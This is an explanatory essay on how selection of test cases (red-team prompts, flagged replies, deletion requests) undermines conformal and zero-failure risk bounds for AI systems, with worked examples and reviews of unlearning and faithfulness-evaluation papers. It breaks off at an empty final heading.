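# Calibrating AI risk estimates when the cases that matter are selected, not sampled

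## What a calibrated risk estimate promises and what it assumes

A risk estimate is a number for how often an AI system will do something harmful or wrong, such as giving working instructions for a poison or repeating a private address from its training data. Testers can't observe that frequency directly because most of the cases lie in the future, so they run the system on a finite set of cases, count the failures and infer from the count how often it will fail in future cases. An estimate is calibrated if statements inferred this way are right as often as the tester claims.

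Developers and governments already rely on such estimates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat the results as their main empirical evidence. The statistics are mostly old and well understood, but they assume that the tested cases and the cases of concern come from the same source. In safety work, someone has often picked one or the other on purpose.

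### Two meanings of calibration

People use "calibration" for two properties. The first is that a model's stated probabilities match how often the event happens, so the event happens in about 20 percent of the cases to which the model gives a probability of 20 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives this condition as P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X), where X is the input, f(X) is the stated probability and Y equals 1 if the event happens.

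Calibration does not require a monitor to distinguish risky prompts from safe ones. If 3 in 100 prompts lead a chatbot to a harmful answer, a monitor that assigns every prompt a 3 percent risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which prompts to block.

Calibration is also harder to check than it looks. The usual check sorts the stated probabilities into bins and compares each bin's average with the observed frequency. The textbook gives an example where this check fails. The event always happens for inputs in the middle half of a range and never happens outside it, while the model assigns every input a probability of almost exactly 50 percent, rising very slightly across the range. With two bins, the measured error is close to zero. But because of the slight rise, each probability belongs to a single input, for which the event is either certain or impossible, so the true calibration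 error is one half.

The other meaning of calibration concerns sets, intervals and bounds. For example, a tester might say with 95 percent confidence that the harm rate is below 1 percent, or give a range that should contain the right answer nine times in ten. Coverage is the probability that the set, interval or bound contains the true outcome, and the statement is calibrated if coverage is at least the stated level. This doesn't require any individual probability to be right, so even a terrible model passes if the intervals around its predictions are wide enough. Most formal guarantees about AI risk are about coverage or something close to it.

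Both properties depend on the distribution of cases. A rain forecaster whose percentages are right in Seattle may be badly off in Phoenix using the same method.

### Source, target and harm rate

The source distribution, P_S, is the distribution from which the test or calibration cases come. The target distribution, P_T, is the distribution of cases the risk claim is about. The harm rate is the share of cases in a stated distribution on which the system produces a harmful output under a stated scoring rule.

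Under these definitions, a harm rate depends on more than the model. Kaur makes this point about red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures. The observed rate depends on the model, how testers elicit outputs, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even when the model stays the same.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction for ordinary benchmarks. Its *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of NIST's publication AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the particular questions in a test and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider set of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark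 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, which may not be like the questions users ask.

Source and target can differ in two directions. Sometimes the tester has ordinary data and wants a claim about chosen cases. The main example is machine unlearning, in which a company tries to remove a person's records from a trained model at their request, without retraining from scratch. These records are called the forget set. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that the company should then give the person a statistical bound on the model's outputs. They define one distribution for the data the model keeps and another for the data it should forget. A bound calibrated on ordinary held-out cases has the wrong source if the person's question is about their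 own records.

Red-team prompts create the opposite mismatch. Testers or search programs chose the source cases because they seemed likely to cause trouble, while the target is ordinary use, where most people want help with routine tasks such as writing an email. Kaur lists "distributional validity", meaning that the test inputs represent the deployment inputs, as a separate requirement from having enough data. A larger sample of red-team prompts would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't represent ordinary use.

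### Exchangeability

The formal version of "same source" is exchangeability. A collection of cases is exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. For a risk estimate, the collection has to include both the calibration cases and the new case.

The textbook's smallest example has two variables, which can stand for the answers to two prompts, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Both answers are harmless with probability 1/8, and both are harmful with probability 1/8. The probability that only the first is harmful is 3/8, as is the probability that only the second is. The answers are exchangeable because swapping the prompts leaves these probabilities the same. They are not independent, because the second answer is harmful half the time overall but only a quarter of the time when the first is harmful. Exchangeability allows this dependence as long as the order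 of the answers doesn't affect the probabilities.

If the probabilities shift so that "harmless, then harmful" has probability 1/2 and "harmful, then harmless" has 1/4, the first answer is harmful with probability 0.375 and the second with 0.625. If the first prompt is the calibration case and the second is the one that matters, the calibration case understates the risk.

Independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d. draws) are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a shuffled pile. If a tester shuffles 20 logged conversations and sets one aside, that conversation is equally likely to hold any rank from mildest to worst. This no longer holds if the tester sets it aside because it looked worrying.

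### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, turns that fact about ranks into a guarantee. Most people use the split version. The symbol α denotes the miss rate the user will tolerate.

1. Train the model on one part of the data, and choose a nonconformity score: a number for how badly a case fits the model's prediction, with larger meaning worse. For a numerical prediction the distance between prediction and truth will do.
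2. Compute the score for each of n calibration cases that played no part in training.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, the brackets meaning "round up". Call this score q.
4. For a new input, return every possible answer whose score would be at most q.

Suppose an automated grader predicts the severity, from 0 to 100, that a human reviewer would assign to a chatbot's reply. There are 19 calibration replies and α is 0.1, so k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 12 points and the grader predicts a severity of 40 for a new reply, the interval runs from 28 to 52.

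The proof that this works at least 90 percent of the time uses the rank of the new reply's unseen error among all 20 errors, the other 19 being the calibration errors. If there are no ties, the interval contains the reviewer's score exactly when the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error, which means it is among the 18 smallest of all 20. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks, so the probability is 18/20, or 90 percent. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up. Ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

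The argument holds however good the grader is, but a bad one produces wide intervals. Too little data has a similar effect. With eight calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is nine, but there are only eight scores, so the method returns every possible answer.

The same-source assumption is needed only for the claim that all ranks are equally likely. If new cases come from a P_T on which errors run larger, the new error is more likely to fall in the top ranks, and coverage drops below 90 percent. Weighted versions of the method adjust the ranks when the tester knows how the two distributions differ. The tester can also make the ranks unequally likely by accident. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a textbook exercise in which someone calibrates two models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. The guarantee then fails even with exchangeable data, because the calibration cases,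 but not the new case, were used to choose the score.

### What "marginal" leaves out

The 90 percent guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases but need not hold within any particular group. Suppose 95 percent of traffic is routine, with coverage of 94 percent, and the other 5 percent consists of medical questions, with coverage of 14 percent. Average coverage is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90, so the guarantee holds even though the intervals for medical questions miss the true value 86 percent of the time.

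The average is also over the calibration sets that the tester might have drawn. A tester has only one such set, and its long-run coverage may be somewhat above or below 90 percent. For i.i.d. data without ties, and when (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the textbook shows that coverage follows a Beta distribution (a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1) with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). At α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and just under 1 point with 999. Exchangeability alone does not guarantee this result.

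The guarantee also doesn't apply to a batch of intervals as a whole. With a large calibration set, the chance that ten 90 percent intervals all contain their true values is close to 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent.

### From coverage to other losses

Users often care about an error other than missing the true answer. For a filter that removes harmful passages from long documents, it may be the fraction of harmful passages that get through. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the conformal argument to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious.

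Let λ be the setting for caution, say the filter's strictness, and let B be the largest possible loss. The method picks the smallest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × (average calibration loss at λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The left side is the average loss over n + 1 cases if the unseen case has the worst possible loss. With 1,000 calibration cases, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the average calibration loss must be at most 0.0991, which is only slightly below α. The expected loss on the new case is then at most α.

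To see why, suppose a tester could see all n + 1 losses and picked the smallest λ that brings their average to α or below. Reordering the cases would not change that choice. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. The real method assumes the worst about the unseen case, so it picks a setting at least as cautious, and more caution never increases the loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the procedure reduces to split conformal prediction.

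In one experiment, the 2022 paper pooled several public collections of gut polyp images and set a segmentation model to miss at most 10 percent of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images and 781 validation images, the mean miss rate was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. On average, the model was therefore only slightly more cautious than the target required. But random splitting makes the calibration and validation images exchangeable, so the result checks the method and gives no evidence about images from a new hospital.

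The guarantee also requires that the loss never rise with caution. Otherwise, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B whatever α the user asked for. The 2022 remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, which is safe but can be very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method directly to losses that can rise with caution. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid procedure of this type. The construction still requires calibration and test cases to be exchangeable.

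The earlier *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) needs no such condition on the loss. It tests, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that the setting's true risk exceeds α. The calibration data yield a p-value, which bounds the chance of a result this good if the hypothesis were true. The method keeps the settings whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the permitted error δ by the number of settings. Another fixes an order in advance, tests each setting at the full δ and stops at the first whose p-value exceeds δ.

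With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that survives has true risk of at most α. This guarantee is about the calibration set the tester actually drew, with at most a δ chance of failing, whereas conformal risk control bounds an average over possible draws. The guarantee requires i.i.d. calibration data, and sometimes no setting survives. It also depends on the same-source assumption, because "true risk" means the expected loss under P_S, the distribution that supplied the calibration data, and a p-value computed from that data does not test the risk under P_T.

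### Zero failures in n trials

The simplest bound needs no model or scores. If a tester runs n independent trials, each with the same unknown failure probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. When no failures occur, the upper 95 percent limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n, the "rule of three".

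| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting zero deaths from the new keyhole operations as if the risk were zero. The same rule applies to AI testing. According to Kaur, it takes 299 prompts with no harmful response to rule out a 1 percent harm rate while keeping the risk of false certification below 5 percent.

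When some trials fail, the exact upper limit is the value of p at which there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. This is the Clopper-Pearson limit, published in 1934. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, works through a case with 12 failures in 1,600 trials, where the observed rate is 0.75 percent and the upper limit is 1.21 percent.

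The rule of three puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against the common mistake of reading three as the upper limit on the number of failures in a future run. If the true rate were exactly 3/n, another n trials would produce three failures on average, and more than three about 35 percent of the time.

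Trials may not be independent even when they appear to be. If a tester makes 3,000 prompts by rephrasing 30 originals, and the model responds the same way to every version of an original, there are effectively 30 trials, and the limit is 9.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

Under the same-source assumption, every trial, past and future, has the same probability of harm, p. Scholz describes the risk as one for future operations "under the same set of conditions". So 3,000 clean answers to prompts drawn at random from ordinary traffic put the harm rate on that traffic below 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, but they put no useful limit on the harm rate among attempts to extract a deleted record. If such attempts make up one prompt in a million, the sample almost certainly contains none, so the model could fail on every such attempt and still give 3,000 clean answers.

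## How selection breaks the guarantee

Attempts to extract a deleted record are rare in ordinary traffic, and they matter because someone chose to make them. Selection is any process that makes some cases more likely than others to be tested or to be the ones of concern.

How selection affects a guarantee depends on what drives the selection. Selection may depend on recorded features, such as a prompt's topic or language, on a rule computed from the data or the model's own predictions, or on earlier results. It causes the most trouble when it depends on the outcome itself. All of these kinds of selection undermine the claim that the new case is equally likely to hold any rank among the calibration cases, but some leave the tester with a smaller set of cases for which the claim is still true.

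### Selection by recorded features

Suppose a developer calibrates on all its traffic, but a hospital cares only about medical questions. The ranks are no longer equally likely, because the hospital's questions come from one part of the traffic and most calibration cases come from elsewhere. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that exchangeable cases remain exchangeable within any group fixed in advance. The developer can therefore restore coverage for medical questions by computing a separate cutoff q from the medical calibration cases. For the method to rule out any answer, each group needs at least nine calibration cases of its own for 90 percent coverage, and at least 99 for 99 percent.

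A developer who has only the overall guarantee can still say something about a group, though often very little. Let a be the overall miss rate, g the group's share of cases and m the miss rate within the group. Misses within the group are some of the misses overall, so g × m ≤ a, and therefore

m ≤ a / g.

If the allowed overall miss rate a is 5 percent and a group makes up half of all cases, the miss rate within that group is at most 10 percent. If the group makes up 5 percent of cases or less, the guarantee places no limit on its miss rate. For instance, if coverage is 96 percent on 99 percent of cases and zero on the remaining 1 percent, overall coverage is 0.99 × 0.96 = 95.04 percent, which satisfies a 95 percent guarantee even though every interval for the small group is wrong.

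The bound implies that a stricter overall guarantee can protect every sufficiently large group, but the intervals this requires are usually far too wide to help. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor predicting how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. To get 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, the doctor could use 99.5 percent intervals for everyone. They prove that no method can do essentially better on expected interval length if it must protect every such group without assumptions about the distribution. Protecting each individual patient, again without assumptions, takes intervals of infinite expected length when features vary continuously. Testers therefore have to name the groups they care about beforehand, or at least narrow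 down which groups could matter.

### A chatbot with rare sensitive requests

The same arithmetic applies to harm rates. Consider a chatbot whose monthly traffic is 99 percent ordinary requests, with a harm rate of 0.01 percent, and 1 percent sensitive requests, such as questions about dangerous chemicals, with a harm rate of 2 percent. The harm rate on all traffic is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.0299%.

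Someone who knew only this rate and the share of sensitive requests could conclude that the harm rate on sensitive requests is at most 0.0299% / 0.01 = 2.99%. The actual rate, 2%, is not far below that limit because sensitive requests account for two thirds of all the harm.

A random sample of 1,000 requests would include about ten sensitive ones, and about 74 percent of such samples would contain no failures, so testers have good reason to pick their prompts instead. Suppose their test set has 900 sensitive prompts and 100 ordinary ones, drawn at random within each type.

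| | Ordinary | Sensitive | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 0.01% | 2% | |
| Share of traffic | 99% | 1% | 0.0299% |
| Share of test set | 10% | 90% | 1.80% |

The expected number of harmful answers is 18.01, or 1.80 percent of the test set, which is about 60 times the rate on real traffic. If the testers observe 18 failures, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.8 percent. That interval is valid for prompts mixed in these proportions but far too high for the month's traffic.

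This is an example of covariate shift. The test set and the traffic contain different mixes of inputs, but a given type of input is equally likely to cause harm in both. The testers recorded each prompt's type, so they can correct for the selection if they also know each type's share of the traffic.

### Selection by a rule

A company may send a chatbot's reply to human reviewers only when an automated grader predicts a severity above 60, or release a reply without review when the grader's prediction set is small. Marginal coverage can fail badly for replies selected this way. A noisy grader's highest predictions include a disproportionate number of overestimates, so the error on a flagged reply tends to rank higher among the calibration errors than the error on a randomly chosen reply would.

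*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a case from drug discovery. A model produced prediction sets for whether candidate compounds would be active against a disease target, with a nominal miss rate of 1 percent. Researchers would naturally follow up the compounds whose set contained only "active", but more than 30 percent of those sets were wrong. Under the a/g bound, this is compatible with the 1 percent guarantee if such compounds make up no more than about 3 percent of all candidates.

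The tester can recover a valid guarantee here too by applying the same rule to the calibration cases. If the rule flags predictions above 60, the tester computes q only from calibration replies with predictions above 60. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works for any symmetric rule, meaning one that selects the same cases regardless of their order.

Some rules compare new cases with each other, such as "review the ten replies with the highest predicted severity this week". Calibration replies were not part of that comparison, so the rule neither selected nor rejected them. Jin and Ren put each calibration case in the new case's place and run the rule again. They then compute the interval using only the calibration cases that the rule would have selected. The resulting coverage holds among selected cases for any rule that ignores the order of the calibration data. In their experiments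 on drug discovery and health risk prediction, ordinary intervals covered the selected cases too rarely under some rules and more often than necessary under others.

The repair requires a rule that the tester can run again, such as a software threshold. A reviewer's sense that a conversation looked odd usually doesn't qualify.

### Selection in response to earlier results

If a tester looks at the first results before deciding what to test next or what to claim, the order of the cases can matter, and exchangeability then fails.

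*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains that the coverage guarantee holds only if the user fixes the confidence level before seeing the data. Someone who finds the 95 percent interval uselessly wide and switches to 80 percent no longer has a valid 80 percent guarantee.

Zero-failure tests have a similar weakness. At 95 percent confidence, 299 clean answers rule out a harm rate of 1 percent. Suppose a developer runs 299 prompts, finds a failure, patches the model and repeats the test with new prompts until a run is clean. If the patches do nothing and the harm rate stays at 1 percent, each run has about a 5 percent chance of being clean. Over 14 runs, the chance of at least one clean run is slightly above 50 percent. If the developer reports only the last run, readers can't distinguish it from a single planned test.

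Adaptive selection doesn't always destroy exchangeability. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies which past cases to use for calibration when cases arrive one at a time and a system decides as it goes which of them need an interval. In an experiment with a target miss rate of 40 percent, only one existing strategy met the target. The paper's own strategies, designed to keep the chosen calibration cases exchangeable with the new one, also met it. These guarantees depend on knowing exactly how past results influence selection. That is harder to know when people select themselves by asking for deletion after seeing what a model reveals about them, or when a program searches for failures.

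### Selection by the outcome

Sometimes a case matters because the model got it wrong, as when a user complains, a journalist publishes a screenshot, or a moderator notices something alarming. Selection is hidden when it depends on the outcome, or on causes of the outcome, in ways the recorded features don't capture.

Suppose a user complains about one of a company's 20 replies. The company treats the other 19 as calibration cases and computes a 90 percent interval for that reply's severity. As before, the interval misses when the reply has one of the two largest errors out of 20. If all replies were equally likely to provoke the complaint, this would happen 10 percent of the time. Now suppose the two replies with the largest errors are each ten times as likely to provoke it as any of the other 18. The chance that the complaint is about one of those two is 20/38, so coverage drops from 90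 to 47 percent.

Rerunning the selection rule can't help here, because the rule depends on the new case's true outcome, which the company doesn't know. The company also can't find a suitable subset of calibration cases by looking at recorded features. It needs outside information about how complaints depend on errors.

### The size of the bias

A short formula gives the bias that selection causes in an average. Let Y be the outcome, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and let π be the probability that a case enters the sample. The average outcome among selected cases is E[Yπ] / E[π], since each case counts in proportion to its chance of selection. Subtracting the true average E[Y] gives

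bias = Cov(Y, π) / E[π].

The bias is therefore the covariance of outcome and selection probability, divided by the overall selection probability.

In the chatbot example, suppose the month has a million requests. The test set includes 900 of the 10,000 sensitive requests, or 9 percent, and 100 of the 990,000 ordinary ones, or about 0.01 percent. Dividing the covariance, about 0.0000177, by the overall selection probability, 0.001, gives a bias of 1.77 percentage points, which is the difference between 1.80 and 0.03 percent.

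If selection is unrelated to the outcome, the covariance is zero and the average is unbiased, even if the sample is unrepresentative in other ways. A bigger sample doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. Doubling every case's chance of selection, for example, doubles both the covariance and the overall selection probability, so the bias stays the same.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) uses this identity to examine the common practice of testing faithfulness only on problems that the model originally answered correctly. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and it is faithful if it reflects the computation that actually produces the answer. One way to test this is to change an intermediate step and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

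Pan and Pan built arithmetic problems for which a program could compute the right answer both before and after the change, so they could score every problem. The model GLM-5.3 responded appropriately to the change on 50.7 percent of 1,000 problems. It had originally answered 51.5 percent of the problems correctly, and on those it responded appropriately 58.1 percent of the time. Scoring only those problems raised the result by 7.4 points (95 percent interval 4.3 to 10.4). The gap was also positive for the three other models that made some mistakes, though for two of them the interval included zero. Part of the gap comes from counting unreadable responses as failures, but when Pan and Pan dropped those responses, the gap remained positive for all four models.

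An obvious explanation is that easy problems are easier both to answer and to update. Pan and Pan checked this by grouping the problems by number of operations. Differences between these groups accounted for 42.8 percent of the GLM-5.3 gap, and another measure of difficulty accounted for only 26.6 percent. A recorded feature can therefore be relevant and still leave most of the selection unexplained. Pan and Pan recommend a simple solution for this case, which is to score all the problems, including those the model got wrong.

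### Why more data can make things worse

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, takes the covariance identity a step further. Suppose a sample contains a fraction f of a population of N cases. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and let ρ be the correlation, across the population, between the outcome and being in the sample. Then the error of the sample average is exactly

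error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

This result comes from replacing the selection probability in the earlier formula with an indicator that is 1 for cases in the sample and 0 for the rest. The indicator has mean f and standard deviation √(f(1 − f)), and the covariance is then ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. The formula holds however the sample was obtained, provided the recorded outcomes are correct.

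The three factors measure the quality of the data, the quantity of the data and the difficulty of the problem. Random sampling works so well because it makes ρ tiny. In a simple random sample, ρ² averages 1/(N − 1). When people choose whether to answer a survey, nothing guarantees that ρ will be this small. Meng shows that the error, divided by the standard error of a simple random sample of the same size, is √(N − 1) × ρ. If ρ stays the same, this ratio grows with the population, which Meng calls the Law of Large Populations.

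Even a very small correlation can therefore make an estimate much less accurate. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump. Suppose 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, state their preference. With a correlation of that size, the average is only as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400 people. The true margin of error is about 5 percentage points, while the standard formula gives 0.06 percentage points. At a 1 percent overall response rate, this correlation arises if Trump supporters are about 0.1 percentage points less likely than others to respond.

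Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." More data makes the interval narrower but leaves it centred in the wrong place. In the chatbot example, ten times as many prompts in the same 90-to-10 mix would narrow the interval from about 1.1–2.8 percent to about 1.5–2.1 percent, still far above 0.03 percent. The correlation in the original test set is only about 0.03, yet the set's raw average estimates the harm rate on all traffic with about the same mean squared error as a single request drawn at random.

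Researchers can't estimate ρ from the sample alone, because it contains no unselected cases. They need an external benchmark, as they had for US vaccination rates in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared several surveys with official counts. One survey, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week, but its estimate could be no more accurate than one from a random sample of 10 people. Another, with just over 10,000 responses in five months, tracked the official figures well. AI developers rarely have an official count of harmful answers to check against.

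### An experiment with chatbot ratings

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the effect on data where they knew the truth. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people compared replies from language models, rated each from 1 to 100 and chose which one to continue with. They treated its 68,371 rated replies as the traffic of a deployed system, then simulated a company whose human graders see too many of the replies that users disliked.

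Chosen replies entered the sample at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones. Participants gave the replies they chose an average rating of 81.7, against 54.1 for the others. When the sample was 5 percent of all replies, the correlation between a reply's rating and its being in the sample was only 0.029 in magnitude. According to Kawano and colleagues, the resulting bias is typical of opt-in online surveys. The sampling formula and the two averages imply that the sample average was between three and four points too low.

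Kawano and colleagues estimated satisfaction in 63 categories of conversation, treating the samples as random, and repeated the estimation 100 times. The bias persisted as the budget grew, which is what the covariance identity predicts when the relative sampling rates stay the same. The coverage of the nominal 95 percent intervals fell well below 95 percent.

An AI judge would not have solved the problem. Prediction-powered inference, a popular method, has a model grade every case, then uses a smaller set of human labels to correct the model's errors. If the labelled cases are a biased selection, the correction can be biased too. In PRISM, a small OpenAI model predicting the participants' ratings scored chosen replies only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while the participants' own ratings differed by about 28 points. A company that compared the judge's average score in the sample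 with its average on all traffic would therefore have seen a difference of less than one point, and might have concluded that the sample was representative.

PRISM recorded which replies participants chose, so an analyst could have corrected for that selection. Companies often lack such a record. Kawano and colleagues note that conversations often reach human graders because someone complained, an automated system flagged them or a reviewer noticed them, and the labels alone aren't enough to check a model of how those conversations were selected. They recommend starting from a probability sample, in which every case had a known, non-zero chance of being drawn.

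## Deletion requests and guarantees from a reference set

European and Californian laws let people ask a company to erase their personal data. The company can't draw a random sample of these requests in advance, because the people who make them decide which records matter. Removing a row from a database is easy, but a model trained on that row may still repeat it, and retraining a large model after every request would cost too much.

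Machine unlearning is the search for alternatives to retraining that take less computation. The model should lose what it learned from the data to be deleted, called the forget set, and keep what it learned from the rest of the training data, called the retain set. Researchers usually compare the result with a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves random choices, so exact methods aim to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead, for example by gradient ascent, which changes the model's parameters to increase its error on the forget set. A company that uses an approximate method needs some evidence that it worked.

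### A risk bound from other data

One option is to measure the unlearned model's risk on a reference set of held-out cases. Goh, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *FROC*, do this for language models. They define a risk that rises when the model forgets too little or loses too much ability elsewhere. They average it over N reference cases, none of which are in the forget set, and turn the average R̂ into an upper limit that they call the conformal unlearning risk:

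α̂ = min{ h⁻¹(ln(1/δ)/N; R̂), Φ⁻¹(δ/e; N, R̂) }

Both terms are standard statistical limits on a true average, given the observed average and a permitted error probability δ. The first uses h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), which measures how far apart the failure rates a and b are. The second uses the binomial distribution. If 50 of 1,000 reference cases fail and δ is 5 percent, α̂ is a little under 7 percent. Goh and colleagues repeat the calculation for many settings of an unlearning method, correct for the number of settings, and keep those that meet the user's target.

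The resulting condition applies to a test case from D, the distribution that the reference cases represent. If the reference cases are ordinary text, α̂ describes the model's behaviour on ordinary text. For records like the deleted ones, it implies only that the failure rate is at most a/g, where a is the overall failure rate and g is the share of D that resembles those records. With an overall limit of 7 percent, the model could fail every time on a group that makes up less than 7 percent of D, and one person's records make up far less than that.

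In their abstract, Goh and colleagues nevertheless describe the conformal unlearning risk as an estimate of the probability that forgotten samples still influence the model. The deleted items do enter the method elsewhere, since the risk score includes the model's average loss and accuracy on the forget set. But these averages have no confidence limit, and the score adds them to a penalty for lost ability. A setting that causes little forgetting and little loss of ability can therefore get the same score as one that causes more of both.

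The inequality also has problems even where it is meant to apply. Goh and colleagues state that the risk of a new case is at most α̂ with probability at least 1 − δ. But limits of this kind apply to the average risk across cases, and δ is the chance of drawing a misleading reference set. Suppose 10 percent of cases have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. With δ at 1 percent, a large reference set gives an α̂ slightly above 10 percent, but only 90 percent of cases have a risk below it, instead of the required 99 percent. The formula also requires risks between 0 and 1, while the smoothed penalties in the score have no upper limit.

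Goh and colleagues say they treat the condition as a "risk budget" for choosing between settings, not as a formal guarantee, and they leave a provable guarantee to future work. A rough score may be good enough for comparing methods. In their tests, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text gave almost no risk for two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and AmberChat. For a third, RedPajama-7B, only a different variant had low risk. The measured risk also rose as the reference set grew. If the failure rate stayed fixed, a confidence limit would fall as the set grew, so the score is probably not behaving like one. Goh and colleagues attribute the rise to larger sets being a stricter test.

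Goh and colleagues also plot risk against a Hellinger radius, which limits how far the test distribution may move from the reference distribution. Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Risk grew with the radius, as one would expect. They cite the formula for α̂ as the source of the radius, but the printed formula doesn't contain one. They leave tolerance of distribution shift to future work.

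Even a working version would have trouble with deletion requests. If the target is a group that makes up a share g of the reference distribution, its Hellinger distance from that distribution is √(1 − √g), which is 0.95 for a group of 1 percent. If the model fails on 5 percent of reference cases, the distribution containing only those failures is at a distance of 0.88. A radius large enough to include the 1 percent group therefore also includes the failures-only distribution, so the worst-case failure rate within that radius is 100 percent.

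### Random and chosen deletions

A reference set can stand in for the deleted items in one situation. Suppose the training examples are independent draws from a population, someone picks the ones to delete at random without looking at them, and the company retrains from scratch. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the retrained model's expected loss on the deleted examples then equals its expected loss on the whole population. The retrained model depends only on the retained examples, so the deleted ones are equivalent to examples from the population that nobody collected.

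If a retrained image classifier is 93 percent accurate on new images, its expected accuracy on randomly deleted images is also 93 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that low accuracy on the forget set is the wrong goal for random deletion. A method that reduces this accuracy to zero by damaging the classifier makes it less like the retrained model.

The proof requires retraining as well as random choice. An approximate method starts from a model that was trained on the deleted examples and may still retain information about them. For example, a chatbot might guess 1 percent of the private addresses in a reference set it was never trained on, but repeat 40 percent of the deleted ones. The reference rate would be 1 percent whether or not the unlearning worked. It matches the rate for the deleted addresses only if the model no longer retains them, so using it as an estimate assumes the result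 the test was meant to check.

People don't request deletion at random. They may ask because their records are unusual or embarrassing, or because the model keeps repeating them. In that case, results from a reference set may not carry over even to a perfectly retrained model.

In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the forget sets that are hardest to unlearn, using two nested optimization problems. The inner problem unlearns a given forget set. The outer problem picks a fixed number of training examples so that the model's loss on them after unlearning is as low as possible, meaning the model still predicts them well.

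They compared these worst-case sets with random ones on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Across a range of forget-set sizes, unlearned models classified the worst-case images correctly more often than the random ones. A membership inference attack, which predicts whether a model was trained on a given example, was also more likely to classify the worst-case images as training data. Results for random sets varied considerably between draws, so a single random test can overstate or understate how well unlearning works.

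The comparison included exact retraining. A retrained model has never seen the deleted images, so it can't be remembering them, and it probably classifies them correctly because the retained images are similar. Fan and colleagues found that deleting the worst-case sets did not reduce the retrained model's accuracy on other images, which fits this explanation. If a correct prediction counts as a failure to forget, a reference set understates the failure rate on a worst-case forget set even when the unlearning is perfect.

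### Requests that respond to the model

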